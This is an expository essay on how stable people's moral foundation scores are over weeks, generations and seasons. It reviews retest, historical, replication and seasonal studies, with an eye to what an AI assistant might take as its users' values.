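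The direction of influence matters to a designer because parties change their positions. If a party that had always praised obedience to the police began to attack them, and its supporters' authority scores then fell, an AI that aimed at those scores would be following the party. Hatemi and colleagues think ideology may be intuitive and partly genetic. In that case, a stable inherited target could still exist, but a designer would not find it in the foundations.

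### Asking the same people again

Moral foundation scores look more stable in shorter retests than in the Australian panel. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) collects earlier results for MFQ-1 from Graham and colleagues, who published the questionnaire in 2011, and from a study by Curry and colleagues. The table lists these alongside the reliabilities Haidt calculated for the six-question scales.

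| Foundation | Retest correlation, Graham and colleagues | Retest correlation, Curry and colleagues | Reliability, Haidt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Fairness | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Loyalty | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Authority | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Purity | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Graham and colleagues' correlations are almost as high as the reliabilities, so measurement error could account for nearly all the change they saw. In Curry and colleagues' results, error leaves much of the change in care and fairness unexplained. This comparison is rough because the reliabilities come from different respondents from the correlations. Haidt also says that MFQ-1's mix of two question formats lowers its alphas, so the scales may be more reliable than the table shows.

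A low retest correlation doesn't mean that people have stopped caring. The correlation depends on whether people keep their places relative to one another, and most people's care scores are bunched near the top of the scale, where one different answer can move someone past many others. Care could therefore be widely shared and still have a low retest correlation. The correlation can also miss real change. If everyone's loyalty fell by a full point between two surveys, nobody would change places and the correlation would be perfect. (Comparisons between age groups and generations look for shifts of this kind.)

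Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong ran a retest using specific cases instead of general statements. They gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should kill the one, and answered again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names so that fewer people would recognise the stories.

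The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66 overall (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.72). An earlier study of similar dilemmas had found the same correlation and described the judgements as highly consistent. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also found that about half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from favouring the killing to opposing it or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, too much to be slight wavering around the midpoint. They were most common in the "Gas" dilemma, at 20% (interval 16% to 26%), and least common in "Transplant", at 8% (5% to 11%).

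So an assistant that asked for a verdict once and acted on it would quite often do something the same person would forbid a week later. Whether this is a fault in the alignment target depends on why people change their verdicts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that philosophers would welcome a reversal based on reflection or a good argument, and they brought their participants back a third time to investigate why their verdicts changed. If somebody changes sides for no reason, the two verdicts can't both be right, and the assistant has no obvious grounds for preferring the later one.

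People can also reverse a verdict while their weights stay nearly the same. If the sister's concern for the residents and her loyalty to her brother are almost equal, a small passing influence could change her decision about the message. Her foundation profile might then be stable enough to serve as a target even though her answer to this question wasn't.

### A study that could settle the dispute

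The Australian twins answered only twice, which made it hard to separate real change from error. Three surveys would help. Suppose loyalty scores correlate at 0.6 between 2026 and 2028, and again at 0.6 between 2028 and 2030. If people's loyalty never really changes, the 2026 and 2030 scores should also correlate at 0.6, because random error doesn't build up over time. If real change accumulates, the correlation over the longer gap will be lower, perhaps 0.45. In that case the questionnaire's reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.45, or 0.8, and loyalty itself correlates at 0.75 from one survey to the next. (The calculation assumes that all three surveys are equally reliable and that what happens to people's loyalty after 2028 depends only on how loyal they are by then.)

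A decisive study would give the full MFQ-2 at least three times over several years to twins, their siblings, spouses and children, and adoptive families. It would measure ideology equally well and correct both measures for error before testing which predicts the other. If foundation profiles were stable and heritable, an AI could treat each person's profile as a lasting target, but it would have to expect people to keep disagreeing. If profiles were stable but not heritable, the AI could still use them as targets for the people who have them, though children raised differently might not share them. If profiles kept changing, the AI would have to keep asking people about their values.

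Even this study would miss any moral concern that everyone inherits to the same degree, because twin comparisons rely on differences between people. Teaching children invented moral rules, in an experiment modeled on the one with the monkeys and the snake, would be a better way to look for such a concern.

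## How moral emphasis has changed across history and generations

To study how a society's morals change over a century, researchers count moral words in old books and newspapers, or compare surveys that used the same questions decades apart. Retesting the same people over a week or two years can't show such long-term change. These sources show that what people write about and what they condemn have changed a lot, but it is less clear whether the moral foundations behind those judgements have changed too.

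### Moral words in a century of books

Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, tracked 304 moral terms in English-language books published between 1900 and 2007. They used word lists that Graham, Haidt and Nosek had compiled, one for each of the five foundations and one for general moral words such as "good" and "evil". Each term scored 100 in the year when it was most frequent, and its score in every other year was a percentage of that peak. The researchers then averaged the scores in each list, so that common words counted no more than rare ones. (They call care "harm" and loyalty "ingroup".)

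| Word list | Course from 1900 to 2007 |
|---|---|
| Care | Gentle fall until about 1960, with brief rises around the world wars, then a steep rise from about 1980 |
| Fairness | Nearly flat, then a fall from the late 1970s |
| Loyalty | Steady rise |
| Authority | Fall until about 1950, rise to the late 1960s, then a fall |
| Purity | Steep fall until about 1980, then a rise |
| General moral words | Much the same as purity |

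The word counts don't fit well with the common story that concern for individuals replaced concern for the group in the twentieth century. Loyalty and purity are both binding foundations, but loyalty words rose over most of the period in which purity words fell. Wheeler and colleagues had planned to compare the binding and individualizing families as wholes, but dropped the plan because the foundations within each family didn't move together.

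They also had trouble with the fairness list. To check whether the words in a list rose and fell together, they split each list at random into two halves and compared them. The other lists had reliabilities between 0.90 and 0.99. For fairness the correlation was −0.82, so when one half of the words became more common, the other half tended to become rarer. The average of such a list means very little, and the fall in fairness words after the 1970s could easily be due to which words happened to be on the list.

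Even a consistent word list measures how often writers bring up a subject, not what they think about it. The late-1960s peak in authority words was strongest for terms such as "defy", "disobey" and "rebel". A book that praises rebels adds as much to this count as one that condemns them, so the peak shows that authority was in dispute, not that people respected it more.

The words behind the steady rise in loyalty language also changed. Words such as "family", "group" and "nation" became more common until about 1970 and then declined somewhat, while words such as "enemy", "foreign" and "terrorist" began to rise steeply in the mid-1960s. Some of the earlier rise may be unrelated to loyalty. Wheeler and colleagues note that scientific books may make up a growing share of the Google collection they used, and scientists often use the word "group". The collection also mixes books from different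 countries, and it reflects what authors published rather than what most people believed.

*The Moral Values of Congress* (Burnett and Atari, 2026) scored 17 million utterances from congressional hearings since 1873, along with a large collection of historical newspapers. Care rose over time in both. The books show the same rise in recent decades, but a gentle fall before 1960. Changes in how much newspapers moralized came before similar changes in Congress. Politicians may have followed the press, or both may have reacted to the same events, with newspapers reacting first. The work is a conference abstract without effect sizes, so the rise in care could be large or slight.

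### How things become moral issues

People can come to see a subject as a moral issue without mentioning it more often. Americans once saw smoking as a matter of taste, and many now disapprove of it. In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues present HistMoral, a system for detecting such changes. It starts from experiments in which people read a word and report what comes to mind. For "smoking", they often say "unhealthy", "addiction" or "bad". A word's moral relevance is roughly the share of its associations that are moral terms.

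HistMoral estimates what these associations would have been in the past, when nobody ran the experiments. It combines data on which words appear near each other in texts from each period, a language model that represents the words' meanings, and a neural network that predicts the moral score. Its estimates cover more than 20,000 concepts in American texts from the 1850s to the 2000s. The moral relevance of diseases was high and grew over time, while that of supernatural beings, such as gods and devils, declined. The moral relevance of "axis" rose sharply in the 1940s and again in the 2000s, possibly because George W. Bush spoke of an "axis of evil".

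Moral relevance correlated at only 0.08 with how often a word appeared, so simple word counts would miss most of these changes. The modern estimates correlated at 0.67 with associations that people gave between 2011 and 2018. That is respectable, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and nobody can run the same check on the 1850s. The scores also don't show which moral foundation was involved. For example, disease could have become a more moral subject because people cared more about the sick or because they blamed the sick for being unclean.

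### Everyday norms twenty years apart

People's accounts of how morals have changed are unreliable. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 poll questions that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 to compare the morals of their day with the past. On 84% of the questions, most people reported a decline, and they were as likely to do so in the early polls as in the late ones. People in 59 other countries mostly reported a decline too. But when pollsters asked about the present, for instance whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before, the answers hardly changed over 55 years. In one experiment, participants said the decline began around the time they were born.

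A better method is to ask people the same questions in different decades. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 situations, such as singing in a library or eating at a funeral. Participants rated each combination they saw from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate). The researchers could compare the answers for 12 of the behaviours with a survey from 2000–2003, and their main comparison covers 22 societies.

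People's judgements had changed very little. Averaged over the situations, the acceptability of crying rose by 0.56 points and that of listening to music on headphones by 0.48, while flirting fell by 0.34 and arguing by 0.31. These changes went in the same direction in nearly all 22 societies, and crying became more acceptable in every one. After adjusting for age and gender, norms overall had become more permissive by only 0.03 points.

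Eriksson and colleagues found that people had become stricter about both inconsiderate and vulgar behaviour. They had expected people to become stricter about inconsiderate behaviour, which offends against care, but more relaxed about vulgarity, which offends against purity. On their account, economic development leads people to give more weight to individualizing concerns, such as care, and less to binding ones, such as purity. They suggest that people may now object to vulgarity because it offends others, in which case it has become partly a matter of care.

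The comparison between societies fits their account better. They measured the weights with dilemmas such as whether to cause someone pain or be disloyal to one's kin, which is close to the choice the sister faces with her brother. Average scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia, where binding concerns counted for most, to 1.3 in Sweden. People in societies at both ends largely agreed about what was wrong with each behaviour. For example, they saw kissing in a job interview as vulgar and laughing loudly in a library as inconsiderate. They differed mostly in how much these faults mattered to them.

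This doesn't show that the same weights changed over the twenty years. The researchers asked what was wrong with each behaviour only in the later survey, so they can't tell whether people in 2001 would have called flirting inconsiderate. Headphones also became far more common, and people tend to approve of whatever they think is common. The samples were not representative either. More than half of the participants in the later survey were students, and their average age was 27.

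### Growing older or being born later

Age differences within a single survey might show how moral emphasis has changed, since older people grew up in an earlier period. Zakharin and Bates estimated that an 80-year-old would score 0.78 standard deviations higher on the binding foundations than an 18-year-old. Care scores were flat across ages, and equality scores were lower among older people. The slopes they report imply a binding gap of about 1.1 standard deviations in the United States sample but only 0.6 in the United Kingdom sample.

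The results also depend on the questionnaire. A meta-analysis of nearly half a million people who took MFQ-1 found slightly higher fairness scores at older ages, so anyone using only that questionnaire would have missed older people's lower scores for equality.

Even a better questionnaire can't separate the effects of ageing from those of birth year, because of a simple identity:

age = survey year − birth year

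In a 2026 survey, for example, everyone aged 80 was born in about 1946. Let *a* be the change in a person's binding score from growing one year older, *b* the difference made by being born one year later, and *p* the change that each calendar year brings to everyone. Someone who is one year older in the survey was also born one year earlier, so the difference between them is *a* − *b*. A gap of 0.78 over 62 years gives:

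*a* − *b* = 0.78 / 62 ≈ 0.0126

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. The table shows three of them and what each would mean after twenty years, if *p* is zero and the population keeps the same mix of ages.

| Explanation | *a* | *b* | Change in the same person | Change in the average adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ageing matters | 0.0126 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Only birth year matters | 0 | −0.0126 | 0 | −0.25 |
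| Ageing and later birth both raise scores | 0.0252 | 0.0126 | +0.50 | +0.25 |

If only ageing matters, an AI should expect each user to change but could keep the same average profile for the whole population. If only birth year matters, each user's profile is a lasting target, but the population's average changes as older people die. Zakharin and Bates think both may matter. People may come to value authority and loyalty more when they take jobs and have children, while each generation grows up in a more liberal culture.

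Following people over time helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. A study that returns to the same people measures *a* + *p*, the combined effect of getting older and of changes in the world around them. A study that compares 30-year-olds in 2026 with 30-year-olds in 2046 measures *b* + *p*, the combined effect of being born later and of those changes. Subtracting the second result from the first gives *a* − *b*, which the first survey had already measured, so there are only two independent equations for three unknowns. Researchers therefore need an outside assumption, for example that nothing in a certain decade changed everybody's scores. A designer doesn't need one for some purposes, since *a* + *p* is how individual users change and *b* + *p* is how the population changes. But she needs to know the causes to predict the next twenty years.

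*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) combined repeated surveys from 94 societies, going back to the 1980s, on 33 specific moral questions, such as those about divorce, lying and the rights of immigrants. The fastest change was in the view that homosexuality can be justified. The odds of holding this view (the share of people who agree divided by the share who don't) grew by a factor of about 1.9 per decade. At that rate, a country where 30% of people held it would reach 45% after ten years and 61% after twenty.

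Generational replacement is much too slow to produce such a rise on its own. If about a sixth of adults die and are replaced in a decade, the newcomers would have to be 90 percentage points more accepting than the people they replaced to raise acceptance from 30% to 45%. Many people must have changed their minds about homosexuality as adults, but this doesn't establish that their foundation profiles changed.

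### How verdicts can change while foundations stay the same

Fixed weights can produce opposite verdicts when the facts change, as they did with location data in the pandemic. New arguments can have the same effect. A woman in 1966 might have faced the sister's decision and kept quiet about her brother, while the sister in 2026 sends the message. The two may weigh loyalty and care in exactly the same way, but the sister may have heard a good argument that the earlier woman never did, perhaps that the residents are owed the same protection as anyone else.

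Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling's moral argument theory explains much of modern moral change by the kinds of arguments that support each side of an issue. It assumes that nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. In the theory's terms, conservatives are people who respond equally to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity, and liberals are people who don't. On most issues, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty favour one side, which gives that side an "argument advantage". For example, acceptance of gay marriage has the advantage because people usually defend it by appealing to fairness and liberty, and oppose it by appealing to purity and authority.

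The theory's formal model shows how this could change a whole society. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favoured opinion, and *P* its share in the whole population. Each year a person has a probability *d* of hearing someone else's argument, and an argument for the other side persuades them with probability *s*. For liberals, the argument advantage *k* (between 0 and 1) reduces the chance that they are persuaded to give up the favoured opinion. The yearly changes are then:

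change in *l* = *d* × *s* × [(1 − *l*) × *P* − (1 − *k*) × *l* × (1 − *P*)]

change in *c* = *d* × *s* × (*P* − *c*)

A hypothetical town has 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and half of each group accepts unmarried couples living together. Let *d* be 0.4, and *s* and *k* both 0.5. In the first year, 50 liberals come to accept cohabitation and 25 turn against it, a net gain of 25. Among conservatives, 50 change each way, so the number who accept it stays the same. In the second year, conservatives hear slightly more arguments in favour of cohabitation because more of their neighbours accept it, and acceptance among them rises by two or three people. If this continues for decades, the whole town comes to accept cohabitation, although nobody has become more liberal or changed how much weight they give any moral foundation.

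The theory can allow that most arguments persuade no one, so it need not conflict with Graham and colleagues' claim that reasoning mostly justifies intuitive verdicts after the fact. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* points out that occasional changes of mind are enough to produce a trend if they happen more often in one direction. Earlier experiments on which arguments persuade liberals and conservatives had mixed results. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people arguments on nine issues and found the pattern the theory assumes.

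### Predicting opinions from arguments

The theory also makes testable predictions. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, used it to forecast answers to the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about moral issues for decades. To measure argument advantage, they used data from people who answered a moral question and then saw a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly". Each person ticked the arguments that supported their own answer and those that others would use for the opposite answer. An opinion's argument advantage is the share of people who ticked an argument in its favour minus the share who ticked it for the other side, averaged over the arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty.

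The forecast then has a simple form, in which the logit of a share is the logarithm of its odds:

logit(future share) = logit(present share) + (α + β × argument advantage) × time

Strimling and colleagues estimated α and β from past trends. They estimated α to be zero, so they expected no change in an opinion whose arguments were evenly balanced.

They first tested the method on the past, using data up to 2010 to predict the popularity of 63 opinions in 2018. The typical error (root mean square) was 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for a forecast that continued past trends and 6.7 for one that assumed no change. The test is imperfect because people may have judged the arguments after hearing how the debates went.

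The real forecast was a stricter test, because the researchers published it before the new data came out. Of the 102 opinions it covered, 60 appeared in the 2021 survey. It predicted the right direction of change for 68% of these, compared with 60% for extending past trends and 50% for guessing. Its typical error was 5.5 points, the same as for extending past trends and only slightly smaller than the 5.7 points for assuming no change. It explained 13% of the variation in how far opinions moved.

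The pandemic made the test harder because the survey moved from home interviews to the web, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Opinions on police violence and on free speech for people who advocate a military takeover also shifted a good deal after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol. When the researchers left out 14 questions connected with these events, the forecast was right about direction for 76% of the rest and explained 39% of the variation. They decided to exclude those questions after seeing the results, so the lower figures for all 60 questions are the safer guide. The 60 questions also aren't independent, because opinions on several aspects of abortion, for example, tend to move together.

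In the study of 94 societies, argument advantage correlated at 0.63 with the speed and direction of change across the 33 questions. Opinion also moved faster in the favoured direction in societies that relied more on individualizing concerns. The theory failed badly on one question, whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Fairness arguments strongly favour equal rights, but support for equal rights seems to have fallen.

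### Changed weights or changed application

These correlations don't show that people's foundations stayed the same. Opinions with good arguments based on care, fairness and liberty would also spread if people everywhere came to give those foundations more weight. The researchers have used both explanations. Eriksson and colleagues expected everyday norms to change because the weights were changing. The theory of arguments treats the mix of liberals and conservatives as fixed. Strimling and colleagues call it plausible that differences between societies in this mix are fairly stable over a few decades, but they did not measure whether the mix had changed.

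Neither explanation easily accounts for the failed predictions. If fairness had gained weight, support for immigrants' rights should have grown. People may instead have been reacting to changed facts, such as how many immigrants were arriving, or to what politicians told them about those facts. A smaller weight on purity does not easily explain the stricter view of vulgarity, which makes sense if people have begun to count offence as a kind of harm. HistMoral's results suggest that such reclassification is common. People who learned that smoking causes cancer could condemn it out of the concern for health they already had.

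Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving comparable samples the same foundation questionnaire every few years, along with questions about particular issues. If people's judgments on the issues changed while their foundation scores did not, the better explanation would be that people were applying the same foundations differently. The questionnaire would have to avoid statements whose meaning changes over time, which is especially difficult for purity. Researchers would also need to repeat the survey for decades, because some changes last no longer than the recession or epidemic that caused them.

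What an AI should store depends on whether people changed the weight they give each moral foundation or only how they apply the foundations. An assistant that learned people's verdicts on homosexuality in 1990, in the country where 30% were accepting, would disagree with most of its users by 2010 and might help keep the old view in place. If only the application had changed, a better design would store the weights and work out new verdicts as facts and arguments came in, though it would still have to judge which new arguments its users would accept. If the weights themselves had changed, the assistant would have to update them as well, and they would be no more permanent a target than the verdicts.

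## How threat, disgust and disease cues shift moral judgement

An assistant that keeps updating how much weight its users give to different values may get answers that depend on when it asks. Suppose it asks the sister how much family loyalty matters while her kitchen smells of a blocked drain, or on the morning after a terrorist attack. If the smell or the news changes her answer, the assistant will record a temporary reaction as her settled view.

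Researchers can test the effect of a smell by experiment, because they decide who smells it. But most research on infection, terrorism and recession compares different places or times, so another difference between them could explain the results.

### Hypnosis, smells and a bitter drink

Disgust is convenient for these experiments because people can feel it without blaming anyone, as with a rotten peach. Anger usually comes with a belief that someone has done wrong, and that belief could explain an angry person's harsh verdict. Researchers therefore provoke "incidental" disgust, which is unrelated to the case that participants judge.

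Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt published the earliest experiment of this kind in 2005. They hypnotised people to feel a brief pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read stories about wrongdoing, half of which contained their trigger word. They rated the same behaviour as more immoral when the word appeared.

In 2008, Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues used cruder methods to induce disgust. Participants judged moral cases more harshly in a room that smelled of a novelty "fart spray". Others sat at a filthy desk, wrote about a disgusting experience, or watched a film scene in which a drug addict digs through a public toilet. These three methods led to harsher judgements only among people who tend to notice their own bodily sensations. In a pilot study, participants who put an arm into a gooey substance judged no more harshly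 than others. The researchers suggested that the goo was such an obvious source of disgust that people discounted it.

The most dramatic result came from Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz in 2011. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet punch or water, and asked them to judge six stories. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. It was 1.09 between the bitter drink and water, and 1.22 between the bitter drink and the punch. With a *d* of 1.09, a randomly chosen bitter drinker would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen water drinker about 78% of the time. (The explanation for the goo fits badly here, since nobody could have missed the source of the taste.)

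### What fifty experiments add up to

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, that tested whether unrelated feelings of disgust make moral judgements harsher. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen control participant about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The average was 0.17 in published experiments and 0.03 in unpublished ones.

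Small experiments can easily produce this gap, and these had about 100 participants each on average. With 50 people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.11, fewer than one experiment in ten will reach that threshold, and those that do will overstate the effect more than threefold. If journal editors prefer significant results, most of the effects they publish will therefore be overstated.

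To correct for this, Landy and Goodwin examined the spread of the published results. Small experiments should scatter evenly around the true effect, but too many had high results. Landy and Goodwin used a standard procedure that restored the balance by adding ten hypothetical missing experiments, and the average effect fell to −0.01 (interval −0.12 to 0.10). The procedure assumes that missing results caused the imbalance, but small experiments might also have found larger effects because they used stronger disgust. The unpublished experiments averaged close to zero, which makes missing results the better explanation.

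Even 0.11 may be too high, because the film scene may make viewers disapprove of the addict, and people at a filthy desk may resent the experimenter who put them there. Either reaction could make their judgements harsher even if disgust had no effect. Schnall and colleagues had also reported that people who washed their hands after the film judged less harshly afterwards, but a replication with a 99% chance of detecting that effect found no difference.

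Landy and Goodwin found that disgust had about the same effect on judgements about purity as on judgements about other offences, though they had expected it to affect purity judgements most. Tastes and smells seemed to have a larger effect than pictures, and imagined disgust had almost none. The bitter drink was therefore the most promising case for a new test.

### The bitter drink in eleven new samples

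In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the drink experiment with 1,137 people in eleven studies at American and European universities. Participants read the original six stories, including one about a man who cooks and eats his dead dog and another about a politician who condemns corruption but takes bribes. They rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 100.

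People rated the bitter drink 5.8 for disgustingness on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.4 for water. But the average judgement was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet one. In the largest study, scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a gap of 1.7 points between bitter and water is very small. Combined across studies, neither comparison was significantly different from zero, and further tests indicated that both effects were smaller than 0.30.

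Among participants who had not guessed the purpose of the experiment, the bitter drink did produce harsher judgements than water (72.4 against 67.9), but the sweet drink produced 72.2, so any flavour seems to have had as much effect as a disgusting one. The scale made from the six stories also had a reliability of only about 0.5. Correcting for that would enlarge a small effect by about 40%, which would still leave it far below 1.09.

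The results are less conclusive for political conservatives because few took part, and this was the group in which Eskine and colleagues had found their largest effect. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Ghelfi and colleagues' work as the only replication of the drink experiment and records it as failed. On the present evidence, a designer has little reason to worry about whether users are near something disgusting when they answer.

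### People who are easily disgusted

People who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and moral judgement. On average, someone one standard deviation above the mean in sensitivity would score about 0.46 standard deviations higher in harshness than someone one standard deviation below it. That difference is about four times Landy and Goodwin's uncorrected estimate of the effect of provoking disgust.

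The correlation between disgust sensitivity and harsh moral judgement doesn't show that sensitivity causes harshness. Landy and Goodwin point out that people often meet body odour or dog mess because somebody has broken a social rule. Those who judge rule-breakers severely may notice such things more, and so feel disgusted more often. Conservatism might also contribute to both sensitivity and harshness.

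The experiments test only whether a few minutes of disgust can alter a moral judgement about something unrelated. Even if brief disgust has no effect, disgust could still have a lasting influence, for example if a strong reaction to rot helps a child learn purity rules over many years.

Even disgust at the act itself may have less influence than beliefs about harm. Landy and Goodwin describe an experiment by Edward Royzman and colleagues in which participants read dilemmas where someone had to commit incest to prevent serious harm. Their verdicts depended more on which choice they thought would cause the least harm than on how much disgust or sympathy they felt.

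### Infection and terrorism

Threat might work differently from disgust, because it can give people a reason to change what they value. A group that faces an epidemic or an enemy may do better if its members stay loyal, obey leaders and keep themselves clean. If so, people should endorse the binding foundations more strongly when they sense danger. *Do moral values change with the seasons?* (Hohm, O'Shea and Schaller, 2024) cites several earlier studies that link binding values to threats in the local environment.

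Comparisons between regions can't establish that infection raises binding scores. Regions with more disease may also be poorer, more rural or more religious, and any of these could raise the scores. People with strong binding values may also prefer to live near others who share them.

Research on the COVID-19 pandemic often examines how moral values affect people's responses to disease, rather than the reverse. Studies cited by Hohm and colleagues found that Americans' moral values predicted their social distancing and vaccination rates. This may mean that values affected how people responded to the disease, but it doesn't show that the disease changed their values. To show that, researchers would need the same people's answers from before the pandemic, and preferably answers from a comparable group that escaped it.

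Terrorist attacks allow a before-and-after comparison because hardly anyone expects them. Chang, Chiang and Wang (2025), in *Under renovation*, mention an unpublished analysis of President George W. Bush's addresses to Congress before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the 2001 speech, his talk of the right thing to do concerned taxes, schools and health care. He treated loyalty as a moral matter only in the 2002 speech. But these are two speeches by one politician, who was about to ask the country to support a war. Even a survey of ordinary citizens before and after an attack would reflect the influence of their leaders' speeches as well as their own fear.

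### Spring, autumn and anxiety

The largest body of evidence on short-term shifts concerns the seasons. Hohm and colleagues analysed 232,975 MFQ-1 questionnaires that Americans completed on the website yourmorals.org between 2011 and 2020. Endorsement of loyalty, authority and purity peaked around March and September and dipped around June and December. Care and fairness showed no consistent cycle.

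The researchers first noticed the pattern in data from 2017 and 2018. Before testing it on eight other years, they registered their plan and fixed the timing of the wave:

y = sin(4πx / 52)

Here x is the week number, shifted so that the peaks come in weeks 13 and 39. The peaks were fixed beforehand, so they couldn't be moved to suit each year's data. Binding values followed the wave in seven of the eight years, all but 2019, while individualizing values followed it in only one.

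Different people answered in different weeks, so the cycle could come from who visited the website. A further sample of 24,199 Americans included more women in spring and more older and wealthier people in summer and winter. The cycle was weak and not statistically significant in the raw averages, but became significant when the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income, religiosity and politics. This makes uneven sampling a less likely explanation, though it can't rule out unmeasured differences. Showing that individuals change with the seasons would require surveying the same people repeatedly.

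Anxiety had a similar seasonal cycle, both in questionnaires and in Google searches for words such as "anxious". It statistically accounted for a small part of the cycle in binding values, about 9% with the questionnaire measure and 21% with the searches. Depression, stress and anger did not account for any of it. The people searching weren't necessarily those answering the moral questions, and something else that changes in spring and autumn could raise both anxiety and binding values. Hohm and colleagues suggest that pleasant weather may calm people in summer and Christmas may do so in winter.

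Results from other countries complicate this explanation. Canada had a twice-yearly cycle like the American one. In the United Kingdom, binding values fell in summer but not in winter, although the British celebrate Christmas too. Australia is a good test because Christmas falls in its summer, and the researchers report two peaks there as well. But for these countries they fitted a curve to the data instead of fixing it in advance. A curve that can have two unequal peaks has four adjustable numbers, and would on average match about 8% of the variation in 52 weeks of pure noise. The Australian cycle accounted for about 8%, compared with roughly 35% in Canada and the United Kingdom, so it may not be real.

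The same caution applies to a later extension of the work, *Seasonal cycles in basic human values* (Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller, 2026). The researchers analysed 31,981 Americans' answers to the Schwartz Value Survey, which asks people how important each of 57 things is to them and scores ten broad values. Four of the ten (conformity, power, achievement and benevolence) had seasonal cycles that remained when they left out any single year or changed their method. Conformity, the closest of the four to the binding foundations, peaked in February and March, with a smaller peak in August and September.

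The fitted curve accounted for 17% of the weekly variation in conformity, about twice what noise would produce, but only 8% of the variation in tradition. Anxiety did not clearly predict any of the ten values. Bazaz and colleagues call the conformity result a partial replication, which seems fair. But the answers came from the same website as the earlier ones, so they are weak evidence that the cycle exists among people who don't visit it.

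### Authority and fairness in a recession

A threat might also change which foundations people connect with morality without changing how much they support each one. For example, a worker might obey her boss in good times to keep her job, but in bad times come to think that obedience is right. Chang and colleagues looked for such a change in 459 million Reddit posts from October 2007 to December 2012, which covers the recession and part of the recovery.

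For each month, they counted the share of posts with at least one word connected to each moral foundation and the share with general moral words such as "moral" itself, then compared the month-to-month changes in these shares. In February 2009, when unemployment rose fastest, their model links an increase of one percentage point in posts with authority words to an increase of about 1.5 points in posts with general moral words. In October 2010, when unemployment fell fastest, that link was not significant. Fairness words showed the reverse pattern and were linked to general moral words when unemployment was falling. For care, loyalty and purity, the link did not vary significantly with unemployment.

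Changes in unemployment did not predict how often people used the words for any foundation. Chang and colleagues infer that endorsement stayed the same while the foundations' moral importance changed. But their word lists combine virtues with vices, so the counts, like those from books, can show that people kept talking about authority but not whether they still supported it as much.

The number of posts also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the analysis rests on 62 month-to-month changes in a single recession. In a second model that allowed for patterns over time, the fairness result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.061). Reddit's users were mostly young men, and they were also reacting to speeches, elections and protests. If the result holds up, a foundation questionnaire could miss a change in moral judgement, because people's scores might stay the same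 while they began to treat authority as a moral matter.

### How large the shifts are

The table puts the main effects on one scale. For the seasonal effect, it uses Hohm and colleagues' estimate for individuals and assumes that responses were spread evenly through the year. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen person from the first group scores higher than one from the second, if scores follow a bell curve.

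| First and second group | Difference in standard deviations | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter drink and water, harshness (Eskine and colleagues) | 1.09 | 78% |
| Disgusted and not, harshness, average in Landy and Goodwin | 0.11 | 53% |
| High and low disgust sensitivity, harshness, from Donner and colleagues | 0.46 | 63% |
| Late March and late June, binding values, from Hohm and colleagues | 0.23 | 56% |
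| Aged 80 and aged 18, binding values (Zakharin and Bates) | 0.78 | 71% |

Two people chosen at random differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, roughly five times the gap between March and June. The season is therefore a very weak predictor of any one person's values. It matters more for averages, because it may shift many people in the same direction. The seasonal wave explained less than 1% of the variation between individuals but about 14% of the variation between weekly averages.

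### Asking on more than one occasion

Developers who collect human feedback often want averages, but a larger sample won't remove an error that all the respondents share. Suppose a company surveys 10,000 Americans about binding values in the last week of March. Random sampling gives the average an error of about 0.01 standard deviations, but the season may have raised it 0.11 standard deviations above the average for the year. Surveying 100,000 people that week would reduce the sampling error to 0.003 but leave the seasonal error unchanged. Spreading the original 10,000 interviews over the year would remove most of the seasonal error at little extra cost.

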